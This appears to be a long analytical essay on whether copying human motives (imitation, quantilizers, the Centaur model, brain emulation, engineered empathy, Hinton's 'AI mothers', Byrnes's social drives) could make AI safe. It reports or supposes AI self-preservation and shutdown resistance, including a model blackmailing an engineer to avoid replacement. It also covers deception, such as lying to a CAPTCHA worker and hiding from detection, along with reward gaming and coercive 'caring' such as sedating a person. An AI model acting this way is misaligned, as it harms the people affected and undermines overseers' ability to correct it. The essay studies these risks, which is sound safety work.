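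Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also covers few of the systems that companies sell. They contrast imitators with systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for good results. They consider long-term planners trained this way a serious extinction risk and want regulators to restrict them without burdening imitators. Today's leading language models begin as imitators, but their developers then train them with reinforcement learning.

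Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty does not reliably constrain the system when the imitator is a learned predictor. For example, in an unfamiliar situation, the predictor has no record of what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions, including ones the person would refuse. A system seeking reward can then choose one of those actions and incur only a small penalty.

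### Choosing from the best things a person might do

Developers add rewards because imitation alone may not make a model capable enough. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. They would instead have a model predict people who aren't in its data, such as a scientist better than any who are. This approach still could not produce work that is beyond every conceivable human.

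The quantilizer is a compromise between imitating people and maximising a score. Jessica Taylor proposed it while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). She was concerned that maximisers find unintended solutions when the score leaves something out. A system told only to make money on the stock market would have no reason to avoid causing a crash.

A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to how likely the person was to take them. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1%. If q is 1, it imitates the person exactly. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always picks the highest-scoring action a person might take.

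This method limits how much more harm the system can do than a person. Keeping only a fraction q of the probability means that the quantilizer picks any given action at most 1/q times as often as the person would. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a) = (1/q) × expected human harm,

where Q(a) and D(a) are the probabilities that the quantilizer and the person take action a, and h(a) is the harm it does. The designers do not need to know which actions are harmful. They need only a good copy of the person's probabilities. The post *when to use quantilization* explains a further result of Taylor's. Among all methods that never take an action more than 1/q times as often as a person would, quantilizing achieves the highest expected score.

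If people cause a disaster in one task out of 1,000,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster in at most one task out of 10,000. That may be acceptable for a system that does a few hundred tasks, but AI systems can do far more. The table assumes that tasks are independent and that one person's career is 10,000 tasks, at one a day for 250 days a year over 40 years.

| Tasks | Disasters expected from an exact copy | Chance that the exact copy causes at least one | Most disasters expected from the quantilizer |
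|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | almost 100% | 100,000 |

Of 100 people with this disaster rate, 99 would retire without causing a disaster, and everyone would consider them safe. An AI copy of one of them, with the same character, would probably cause a disaster within a million tasks. Human institutions tolerate rare failings partly because each person performs so few tasks.

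Copies of one person also tend to make the same mistakes. If a clever lie would persuade the doctor to bend the rules, it will persuade every copy of her, and a swindler with access to one copy can test lies on it before trying them on the others. A second opinion from another copy would also be less useful than one from a different doctor, because the copy would probably repeat the first one's mistake.

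The quantilizer's figures are upper limits, and the true rate depends on whether disastrous actions score well. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the quantilizer causes them about as often as a person does. It reaches the limit only if every disastrous action is among the highest-scoring 1%. This could happen if a kidney allocator were scored on reported survival, because falsifying the reports would score very well.

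The limit also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a task separately. With q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three steps can become 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times as likely as it would be for a person. If people cause a disaster in one such sequence per million, the limit no longer guarantees anything. The system therefore has to choose among whole plans, which are much harder to predict than single steps.

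If a learned imitator copies humans imperfectly and causes disasters in one in 10,000 tasks instead of one in 1,000,000, the upper limit on the quantilizer's disaster rate rises to one in 100. A tenfold or hundredfold error in such a low rate would be very hard to detect, because humans would cause only about one disaster in a million test tasks, leaving little to compare against.

### Centaur

Evidence can partly settle whether imitation is good enough for these arguments. Centaur is probably the most ambitious attempt so far to copy human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta. They collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote them as text. The experiments covered subjects such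 as memory, gambling and learning from feedback. The team then trained Llama to predict the choices, adding 0.15% as many adjustable numbers as the model already had. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of 64% to the choices these participants made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each kind of experiment. (These are geometric averages, converted from the scores in the paper.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

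Centaur also did well on some experiments that differed from its training data. It predicted people's choices when a familiar task about spaceships was changed to be about magic carpets, and when a gambling task with two options gained a third. It predicted people's answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although the team had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training, and it predicted choices in a study of moral decisions. People tended to take longer over choices that Centaur was less certain about, as Hick's law predicts. In a study where participants had to guess how another player would behave in economic games, Centaur, like the participants, predicted human players much better than artificial ones.

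The dispute is about whether Centaur copies human thought or only its results. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, called the model "absurd". According to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), he and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one but works differently. The digit test suggests that copying human choices does not automatically copy human limits, such as the short memory that Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to build in.

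Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions participants received. They chose the four tasks it predicted best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order always to answer J. Centaur did worse but still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of past answers, it still beat those models on two. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether someone tends to repeat an answer.

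The test with the false instruction is weaker than it looks. Centaur was meant to predict a person's choices, and the person in the record still pressed other keys, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. The test with only past answers is more informative, because if a model can do well without knowing what the task is, a high score is poor evidence that it has worked through the task as a person would.

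*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) makes the most important criticism for safety. It distinguishes between predicting a person's next choice and behaving like a person when the model makes the choices itself. A gambler might play one slot machine until it stops paying and then switch to another. A model that always predicts "the same machine again" will be right nearly every time, but it will never switch machines when it gambles on its own.

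Namazova and colleagues found something similar in Centaur. One test used two machines, one that paid out 80% of the time and one that paid out 20%, and the odds swapped after fifty rounds. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a standard learning model, which stood in for human players. But when Centaur played alone, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the losing machine to the end. On a card-sorting task outside its training, it made many more errors than people do.

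The two teams disagree about another gambling task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not respond to the number of turns the way people do. Both results may be correct, because a model can match people's average winnings without matching how they change their behaviour.

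A copycat agent acts alone, so when it makes a choice that a person would not have made, it enters a situation that the person would not have been in. Its training is less useful there, which makes further errors more likely. Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on an imitator that stays human-like through long stretches of acting alone, and Centaur does not always do so over a hundred rounds with two slot machines. Centaur is a modest addition to a 2024 model, so later systems may do much better.

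Bowers's objection that matching human behaviour does not show that a model has a human-like mind also appears in other papers, including *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) and *Not Even Wrong* (2025). *Not Even Wrong* describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". Centaur may still be useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed psychological theories using Centaur in place of human participants, and the paper reports that such theories can also hold for real people.

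None of this shows whether Centaur has anything like human restraint. Its training data came largely from experiments on learning and decision-making, in which participants seldom had a chance to hurt anyone. A system cannot use their choices to learn when a person would refuse to do harm.

### Copying the brain itself

Whole brain emulation, which nobody has done with a human brain, would copy the mechanisms that produce behaviour. Researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to simulate its cells and their connections on a computer. If the simulation were accurate, the copy would feel sympathy and shame for the same reasons as the person, and Bowers's comparison with the two clocks would no longer apply.

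The argument that a copy is as safe as the original is strongest for a brain emulation, but the emulation's scale and circumstances could still cause problems. A kind person might not stay kind if she woke up as software, running a thousand times faster than her friends and controlled by whoever owned the computer. The owner could also edit her, or copy her ten thousand times and keep only the most obedient copies.

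Research towards brain emulation may be more dangerous than emulation itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that such research might first produce an AI that borrows only some of the brain's methods. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who have worked on AI risk, raised a similar concern. Researchers who scan and model brains may discover how the brain learns long before they can reproduce a whole one. They could then build a machine that learns as people do but lacks whatever makes people care about one another.

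This is plausible if the brain's learning method is fairly simple and general, while human concern for others depends on many specialised circuits and years of upbringing. A company could profit from the learning method as soon as it worked, and would have little commercial reason to wait until concern for others could be copied too. The warning is weaker if learning and concern for others depend on the same circuits, or if researchers understand the circuits behind human motives first. Researchers who study brain-like AGI hope to design the missing motives themselves.

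A partial copy would also be harder to test. Developers could test a complete emulation by asking it and the living person it was copied from the same questions and comparing their answers. They couldn't do this with a machine that learned as humans do but had new goals, because there would be no original to compare it with.

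## The worry about human-like reasoning without concern for others

A machine that learned to think as people do, but lacked whatever makes people care about one another, might resemble a psychopath. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) have turned this comparison into an argument about AI in general. They include the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, the psychologist Jonas Kaplan and Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student. Their case, as Crable presents it in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, comes down to four steps:

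1. Feelings help to keep people from harming others. Most people feel for a victim, and those who don't may still fear the consequences for themselves.
2. A machine can learn to recognise feelings and reply sympathetically without feeling anything.
3. In people, reading others well while feeling little or no concern for them is characteristic of sociopathy, or psychopathy, as most researchers call it.
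4. A capable machine with the same profile may therefore harm people when harm serves its aim.

Crable imagines a program that schedules operations and starts putting patients with generous insurance ahead of sicker ones. A human scheduler might feel sorry for the sicker patients, or worry about a newspaper finding out. The program would do neither. In this respect it is worse than a human sociopath, who at least fears pain and punishment.

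Rules alone would not solve the problem, because nobody can foresee every decision a flexible system will face. Kaplan points out that a system that can do useful things its makers did not anticipate can also do harmful ones. Crable adds that threatening to shut the system down could give it a reason to avoid detection.

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Damasio and Kaplan, made a stronger claim about the second step. They wrote that current work on artificial empathy concentrates on reading feelings and performing suitable responses, and that it promotes sociopathic behaviour by overlooking affect. That is too sweeping, because cognitive empathy is as useful for helping people as for swindling them. A machine whose only aim is to comfort lonely patients will do it better if it can tell when they are sad.

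### How far the comparison with psychopaths goes

In *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) compares AI agents to a particular kind of psychopath, one who lacks empathy and remorse but plans carefully and often does well at work. She says both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, and both are good at finding ways to reach a goal. An AI agent built only to win at chess might blackmail its opponent, and one built only to make money might manipulate the market.

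Nerantzi also lists differences. Psychopaths are conscious and can feel pain, but there is not enough evidence to say either of AI systems. An AI agent also pursues goals that somebody else gave it and cannot reconsider them. She thinks the comparison survives these differences, but her subject is whether either kind of agent can be morally and criminally responsible. The difference in goals matters much more for predicting harm than for judging responsibility, because a psychopath who cheats a car buyer wants the money for himself, while the formula that ranks kidney patients by expected survival has no goals of its own.

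The first of the four steps is also disputed. Nerantzi cites research that links moral emotions to decent behaviour, but also philosophers who think people can deeply understand right and wrong without empathy. If these philosophers are right, a machine might be able to as well.

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, takes the comparison further than the USC group does. He argues that only a being with a central nervous system can understand suffering, and that a nervous system has to grow and cannot be manufactured or simulated. He concludes that a machine would be kind only until its calculations favored cruelty. He cites an AI model that needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. When the person asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight.

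That case shows that a model may deceive someone when deception helps with its task, but not that a nervous system would have prevented the lie, since people tell similar ones every day. Stewart's more serious point is that software able to rewrite itself could drop its ethics in an instant. That danger comes from self-modification, so it would apply equally to a machine that had real feelings and could switch them off.

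Some people also think machines do feel something. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2026 that today's models are already conscious, according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. His evidence is that some models notice when researchers are testing them. Critics reply that a program can detect a test without experiencing anything. In October 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that existing systems are not conscious, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

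This dispute matters less to the safety argument than it seems to. Safety depends on whether a machine counts other people's suffering as a reason against an action when it decides what to do. A machine could do that without feeling anything. Consciousness, even with strong feelings, would not guarantee it, since psychopaths are conscious and still lack concern for others.

### Drives and concern

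The fourth step assumes that the machine has a goal that causing harm would help it achieve. Human psychopaths have many such goals, because they want money, status and safety as other people do. A machine might have no such drives, so it helps to consider drives separately from concern for others.

| | Concern for others | No concern for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like drives** (self-preservation, status, dominance) | Most people: concern usually restrains ambition and fear, but sometimes fails | The feared case: a manipulator who harms people to get ahead or stay safe |
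| **No such drives** | A devoted helper with no interests of its own, which can still do harm through bad judgement | An indifferent tool, such as the kidney formula, which does harm only as a side effect |

A lack of empathy by itself produces indifference. The kidney formula feels nothing for the patients it ranks, and it can treat them badly if its weights are wrong. An indifferent program could even kill people if it controlled a dam and took no account of the village downstream. But an indifferent tool does not hold grudges, hide its mistakes or mind being corrected.

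One of Damasio's patients shows that a person without feelings doesn't necessarily become a schemer. Elliot was a successful businessman until a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it damaged his frontal lobes. As Nerantzi recounts, he became emotionally numb and could hardly make trivial decisions, such as choosing a doctor's appointment. Damasio thought Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different options different values. A machine without feelings avoids this paralysis because its developers give it a score that ranks its options. The score partly replaces the role of feelings in human decisions, so the danger depends heavily on what the score rewards.

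Combining human-like drives with no concern for others is much worse. A system that wanted to survive would treat its planned replacement as an attack, and one that wanted status would treat criticism as a threat. Neither system would have any sympathy to weigh against these motives, and both would know a lot about how to frighten or flatter the people in their way.

Whether a machine would have such drives depends on where they come from. According to a contributor's summary in the online discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, sees no evidence that intelligence itself brings a desire for self-preservation or dominance. On this account, evolution gave people those desires, and developers can leave them out of machines. However, language models learn from text full of characters who cling to life and compete for rank, so they may pick up something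 similar by imitation.

A more general reply is that almost any aim creates similar drives if a system pursues it hard enough. Suppose a kidney allocator plans years ahead and aims only to keep transplanted kidneys working as long as possible. It does not value its own existence, but if the hospital plans to replace it with a worse allocator, staying in service would help the kidneys. Control over the surgeons' timetable and a larger budget would help too. Omohundro called such tendencies "basic AI drives" in a 2008 paper. Hinton likewise argues that intelligent agents will quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control.

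This reply is convincing for systems that plan far ahead and will do whatever their aim requires, but less so for a program that only schedules tomorrow's operations, which would gain little by surviving until next week. It also explains self-preservation and the pursuit of resources better than it explains a wish for status.

Drives that arise this way would also differ from human ones. The kidney allocator would let a better allocator replace it, because that would serve its aim, whereas an ambitious official might fight to keep his job. The allocator would gain nothing from revenge, or from humiliating a rival who could no longer interfere. So a system without human drives could still be extremely dangerous to anyone who obstructed it, but human drives would add harms that serve no further purpose.

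### Giving a machine something to lose

The USC group's remedy is to make machines vulnerable. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) objected that the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals does not specify whose goals. Living things have a goal of their own, to stay alive. Their bodies keep temperature, blood sugar and much else within safe limits, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio regard feelings in creatures with minds as the mental expression of how well homeostasis is working.

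They proposed machines that work in a similar way, drawing on advances in soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. Such a machine would have to maintain its internal conditions, and its overriding goal would be to preserve itself. It might then have something like feelings, and a reason to care about what it did.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of this idea with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They let the digits affect the network's learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts itself after each example. The procedure runs as follows:

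1. After every hundred images or so, the network identifies the digit in front of it. It treats digits from 5 to 9 as raising its learning rate by one step and digits from 0 to 4 as lowering it by one step.
2. It tries out the new rate and the old rate on the images it has seen most recently.
3. It accepts the digit's effect if the new rate gives better accuracy, and otherwise rejects it.

The researchers then made the task harder by swapping the labels of two digits from time to time, so the network had to unlearn the old labels. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's performance fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable one kept learning.

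This is modest evidence that self-regulation can make a learner more adaptable. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods that adjust learning rates automatically. The network was also not very vulnerable. In the published pseudocode, it changes its learning rate only after a trial in which the new rate does better, so misreading a digit does it little harm. More importantly for safety, the experiment included no one else for the network to help or hurt.

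Man and colleagues themselves ask what could go wrong with robots built for self-preservation. Drawing on the 2019 proposal, they suggest giving such machines more feelings, so that they can understand the self-interest of others and have empathy. Christov-Moore and colleagues likewise call for AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic.

The order of these steps matters because the first, vulnerability, gives an indifferent tool a drive to protect itself, which moves it towards the feared case in the table. Vulnerability does not guarantee concern for others, since human psychopaths have vulnerable bodies too. Only the second step, concern for others, makes the machine safer. If developers succeeded only at the first, they would have a more dangerous machine than the one they started with.

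Vulnerability also makes shutdown harder. Crable warns that threatening a machine with shutdown may teach it to evade detection, but a machine that already acts to preserve itself would have reason to do so without any threat. Man and colleagues write of their network that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game", and switching it off ends the game. Developers might try to build a robot that guards its battery and joints but is neutral about being switched off. They would have to build in that neutrality deliberately, because a robot usually has to stay on to look after itself.

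### Coupling the machine to other people

One way developers could make a machine take other people into account is Damasio's idea, for which he has received a US patent. As Crable describes it, the machine would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would steady it. But if developers have to decide which actions upset the balance, they face the problem Kaplan raised about rules, since they cannot list every harmful action in advance.

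The other way is to connect the machine's variables to the condition of the people around it. Damasio says an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Simulations in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) give this some early support. Agents helped a partner when their own state was tied to the partner's, but not when they could only observe the partner's needs.

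A simple version of the coupling would have the machine minimise

total strain = own strain + w × other person's strain,

where strain measures how far someone's condition is from where it should be, and w is the weight the machine gives to the other person. Suppose a care-home robot finds a resident on the floor. Lifting him would reduce his strain by 40 points, but it would drain the robot's battery and strain its arm, which adds 20 points to its own. If w is 0, the robot is vulnerable but has no concern for him, so it rolls past him to its charger. It helps only if 40w is greater than 20, which means that w must be above 0.5. If lifting him would damage the robot badly, at a cost of 60 points, w would have to be above 1.5.

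If the robot had no strain of its own, any w above 0 would be enough to make it help. In this simple model, vulnerability makes the robot less likely to help, and it helps only because of the coupling.

The case for making a machine vulnerable must therefore be that it would understand harm better. Stewart doubts that any machine can be made to feel, but he quotes a philosopher who says that nobody can understand inflicting pain without having experienced it. Yet doctors treat many kinds of pain they have never had, and men can be good midwives. A robot that had learned what damage does to its own arm might recognise some unfamiliar dangers to a human arm. It might also draw the wrong lesson, since a robot can replace its arm and a person cannot.

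Coupling has a weakness too, because the robot can judge the resident's strain only from what it sees and hears. It could lower its estimate of his strain by helping him up, but also by sedating him or leaving the room. Coupling therefore imitates affective empathy rather than sympathy, which would require the robot to aim at the resident's good even when he shows no distress.

### Hinton's artificial mothers

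Hinton wants machines that care more about people than about themselves, which means a w above 1 in the formula. He proposed this on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

Hinton believes that people cannot keep much smarter machines submissive. In a Greek account of the speech, Madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης...*, he predicts that such machines will find ways around our rules and may manipulate us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. He expects them to aim for survival and control whatever their other goals. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that he proposes maternal instincts to counter that drive for control. Hinton could find only one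 example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, and he admitted that he did not know how to build the equivalent.

He has repeated the proposal without adding much technical detail. At a 2026 conference in Toronto, he said only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, and called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit. He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an interview published on 19 October 2026, he said humanity would be "toast" without machines that care about us. The next day he again compared AI and humanity to a mother and child, and suggested that the commitment should last even if the machines became able to reprogram themselves. IBTimes UK notes that researchers still have no reliable method for this.

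Hinton has recently said that he believes AI systems are conscious. If they are, developers who make them care more about us than about themselves are creating beings designed for self-sacrifice, which raises an ethical problem. Hinton has also asked whether very intelligent machines might deserve rights.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs, rejected the comparison at the same Las Vegas conference. She called it "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. Her objection is strong if the mother is supposed to be in charge, since babies are safe with good mothers partly because they decide almost nothing. Hinton wrote on a slide in Toronto that AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential", and most adults would not want to be treated that way.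 But Li spoke of AI as a powerful tool that people use responsibly, while Hinton's proposal is for AI that is no longer a tool.

Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, shared some of the worry. He told the conference he was not surprised that some AI systems had tried to blackmail people. In one case from 2025, a model tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced.

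LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented his reply as agreement, calling Hinton's idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years" (quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn...*). He wants systems that can act only to complete objectives people give them, within guardrails built into their design. According to the opinion site illuminem, these guardrails include empathy and submission to humans, as well as simple rules such as not running people over.

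The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests. He relies partly on submission, whereas Hinton turned to maternal instincts because he thinks submission will fail. LeCun's design has an advantage if the guardrails actually limit which actions the machine can take, because the machine would not need to want to obey them. But empathy is much harder to turn into a guardrail than a rule against running people over. Someone would have to define it precisely enough for a computer to apply, including in situations nobody had thought of.

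### Where the mother and baby comparison holds

Hinton's comparison is at its best in showing that care can survive an enormous difference in ability. A mother could easily abandon or overpower her baby, but she almost always chooses to look after it, and she doesn't need orders or the threat of punishment to do so. This makes her a better model than an employee, who may behave well only because a manager can dismiss him.

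A machine that cares about people may also try to keep caring about them. Most mothers would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, because they can foresee what would happen to the children. Hinton likewise expects artificial mothers to keep their maternal instinct because they would not want us to die. This partly answers Stewart's worry that a machine could rewrite its ethics. A caring machine has a reason not to remove its concern for people, just as a machine with a harmful aim has a reason to protect that aim. The caring machine might still change by accident, or because it wrongly believed that a revised version of itself would care for people better.

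The comparison between AI and a mother caring for her baby is misleading about control. A baby's crying gets its mother's attention because she already wants to help, but she decides how to respond. If she is wrong about what is good for the baby, it cannot correct her or replace her. So people who want to remain in charge of AI need more than a machine that responds to their distress.

Maternal love is also partial. A mother on a transplant committee would have to leave the room when the committee discussed her own child, because everyone would expect her to favour that child over a stranger with a stronger claim. An AI that felt maternal towards its owner might lie or steal on the owner's behalf. If it felt maternal towards everyone, it would still have to choose between people when only one kidney was available, and it could not make that choice on affection alone.

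Good parents also gradually give up control as their children grow up, and a grown child can leave. Under Hinton's comparison, people would have no similar future, because the machines would stay more capable than we are and might become even more so. An artificial mother could be devoted to our welfare and still stop us from taking risks we had a right to take.

A few mothers neglect or harm their children, and relatives, neighbours and courts sometimes step in. Hinton mentioned social pressure, as well as instinct, as a reason mothers care for their children. Copies of one artificial mother would all share any flaw in the original, and few outsiders would be strong enough to intervene. Hinton's answer is that other caring AIs would protect us, but that works only if they do not share the flaw.

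Finally, maternal care evolved over a very long time, because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. It depends on complicated biology that nobody knows how to reproduce in a machine. AI developers select for other things, such as correct answers and satisfied customers, and a system that only sounded caring could do well on both.

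## Building sympathy and pride into an AI's reward

Hinton has not explained how to build a machine that cares about people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the organisation Astera, has worked on a version of that problem for years. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes probably the most detailed plan so far for copying some human motives into a machine and leaving others out. He would copy the drives behind compassion and pride and omit those behind spite.

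### A machine that learns as the brain does

The plan to build sympathy and pride into an AI's reward is for brain-like AGI. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits specified by our genes that make eating pleasant when we are hungry and make injuries hurt. Byrnes treats these circuits as the brain's reward function.

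A brain-like AGI would learn a model of the world, use it to imagine an action's possible consequences, and estimate how much reward they would bring. It would revise its estimates when the actual reward was higher or lower. Its goals would develop from the reward function, much as a love of cooking can develop from hunger. Byrnes therefore considers the reward function by far the most important place to intervene.

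Byrnes discussed two approaches in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025). In what he calls controlled AGI, programmers would try to give the AI one specific goal, such as designing a better solar cell. In social-instinct AGI, they would install drives like those that make people kind and let the AI's goals develop from there. His 2026 plan takes the second approach.

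Byrnes assumes for the sake of argument that one group has already built a brain-like AGI that needs little computing power, that superintelligence is close, and that other groups will catch up within two years. He also assumes that attempts to pause AI development have failed. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and recommends his plan only because the others he can think of seem worse.

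### Why he expects a "ruthless sociopath"

An AI that could run a company for years or establish a new science would need a way to find actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that only two methods succeed in practice: imitating skilled people, or searching for whatever actions achieve a goal.

An AI that imitates people picks up some of their decency along with their skills, but one that searches for high-scoring actions considers only what affects its score. If programmers reward it for making people happy, it will consider drugging them. If they punish it for lying, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes therefore expects a brain-like AGI to lie, cheat and steal whenever that increases its reward, unless its programmers find a way to prevent it. People also search for ways to get results, but evolution gave them social instincts.

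Byrnes accepts that today's language models are not like this, because he thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitation. But he doubts that imitation can take AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity, in a similar position, invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and their errors would pile up unless those decisions were based on actual results. After enough centuries, he argues, what they had learned from results would far outweigh what they had absorbed from people.

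One commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could prevent this by repeating character training as the system learned. Character training aims to give a model a stable and decent personality. People interpret new experiences through the values they already hold, and this often strengthens those values. The same commenter doubted that imitation and the pursuit of results are the only ways to learn, since people also learn from things that merely surprise them.

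The box argument is most convincing for a system that learns for a very long time without correction. It applies much less to one that people inspect and retrain every few months. Another commenter pointed out that the growing use of reinforcement learning makes language models a less pure example of imitation than Byrnes suggests. They may also become a partial test of his prediction.

### Four drives and two omissions

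Byrnes developed his account of human social drives in *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2* (both 2025). He thinks the brain treats other people as friends or enemies, to varying degrees, and that this determines how their feelings affect us. "Friend" here covers anyone we are well disposed towards, including people we admire from afar.

| | What the other person feels in general | What the other person feels about me |
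|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good to me and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of me and bad when they think badly of me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good to me | Provocation Reward: it feels good to anger them, so I pick fights |

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and omit the two hostile drives. The simplest way to do this would be to fix the machine's setting permanently at "friend". He isn't worried that a machine without spite would let bullies win, because he thinks sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough for it to stop a bully.

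However, he thinks the machine might need a little spite, perhaps only during training. The brain circuit he proposes works partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels, and a machine that lacked a major human emotion might simulate people badly.

Some commenters doubt that the drives can be separated so neatly. One suspected that whatever produces the friendly pair also produces the hostile pair, and that a more capable system would increasingly resist attempts to separate them. The commenter offered no evidence, but an exchange under *Social drives 2* gives some reason for concern. A reader argued there that the wish for approval cannot explain how people first came to punish those who break norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already know that people who punish liars value honesty.

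Byrnes's answer relied on the hostile drives. For example, when Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth insists on sushi, Alice starts to treat Beth as an enemy. Everyone learns from such conflicts that anger shows what a person values. Carol can then impress Doris, who values honesty, by getting angry at a liar. If Byrnes is right, other people's anger helps keep people honest. A machine could perhaps be honest without ever feeling anger, but human experience would be a weaker guide to its behaviour, because people grow up with all four drives.

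The friend-or-enemy setting is a guess. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can admire a rival, or feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier. Byrnes suggests that we can switch very quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy, depending on what we notice about them. That would explain compassion for the soldier, but if the setting can change from moment to moment, the account is hard to prove wrong. He proposes that two groups of brain cells suppress each other, like those for hunger and fullness, but as far as he knows, nobody has found them.

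### Why sympathy needs pride

Sympathy Reward by itself makes the machine want people to feel good by whatever means, which is a consequentialist motive. A superintelligence with only this drive might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes calls this far from the worst possible future, but he wants people to be free to live ordinary or very strange lives, as they choose.

Approval Reward is meant to prevent this. A child enjoys being praised for honesty, then enjoys imagining the praise, and eventually takes pride in being honest when nobody is there. This pride is about what sort of person one is, so it can rule out an action even when the result would be pleasant. Byrnes points out that people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. They can't be trying to manipulate the cartoon character's opinion, since the character doesn't exist.

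A made-up example shows how the two motives might balance. A machine looks after a widower who keeps falling at home. It can fit the grab rails he has agreed to, sedate him against his will so that he lies in bed feeling blissful, or leave him alone. It chooses the action with the highest score, where

score = w × welfare + pride.

Welfare is how much better he will feel, pride is how well the action fits the machine's self-image, and w is the strength of the machine's sympathy. Leaving him alone scores slightly higher on pride than fitting the rails, because it carries no risk of overstepping.

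| Action | Welfare | Pride | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the rails with his consent | 4 | 5 | 5.4 | **9** | 13 |
| Sedate him for his own good | 10 | −5 | −4 | 5 | **15** |
| Leave him alone | 0 | 5.5 | **5.5** | 5.5 | 5.5 |

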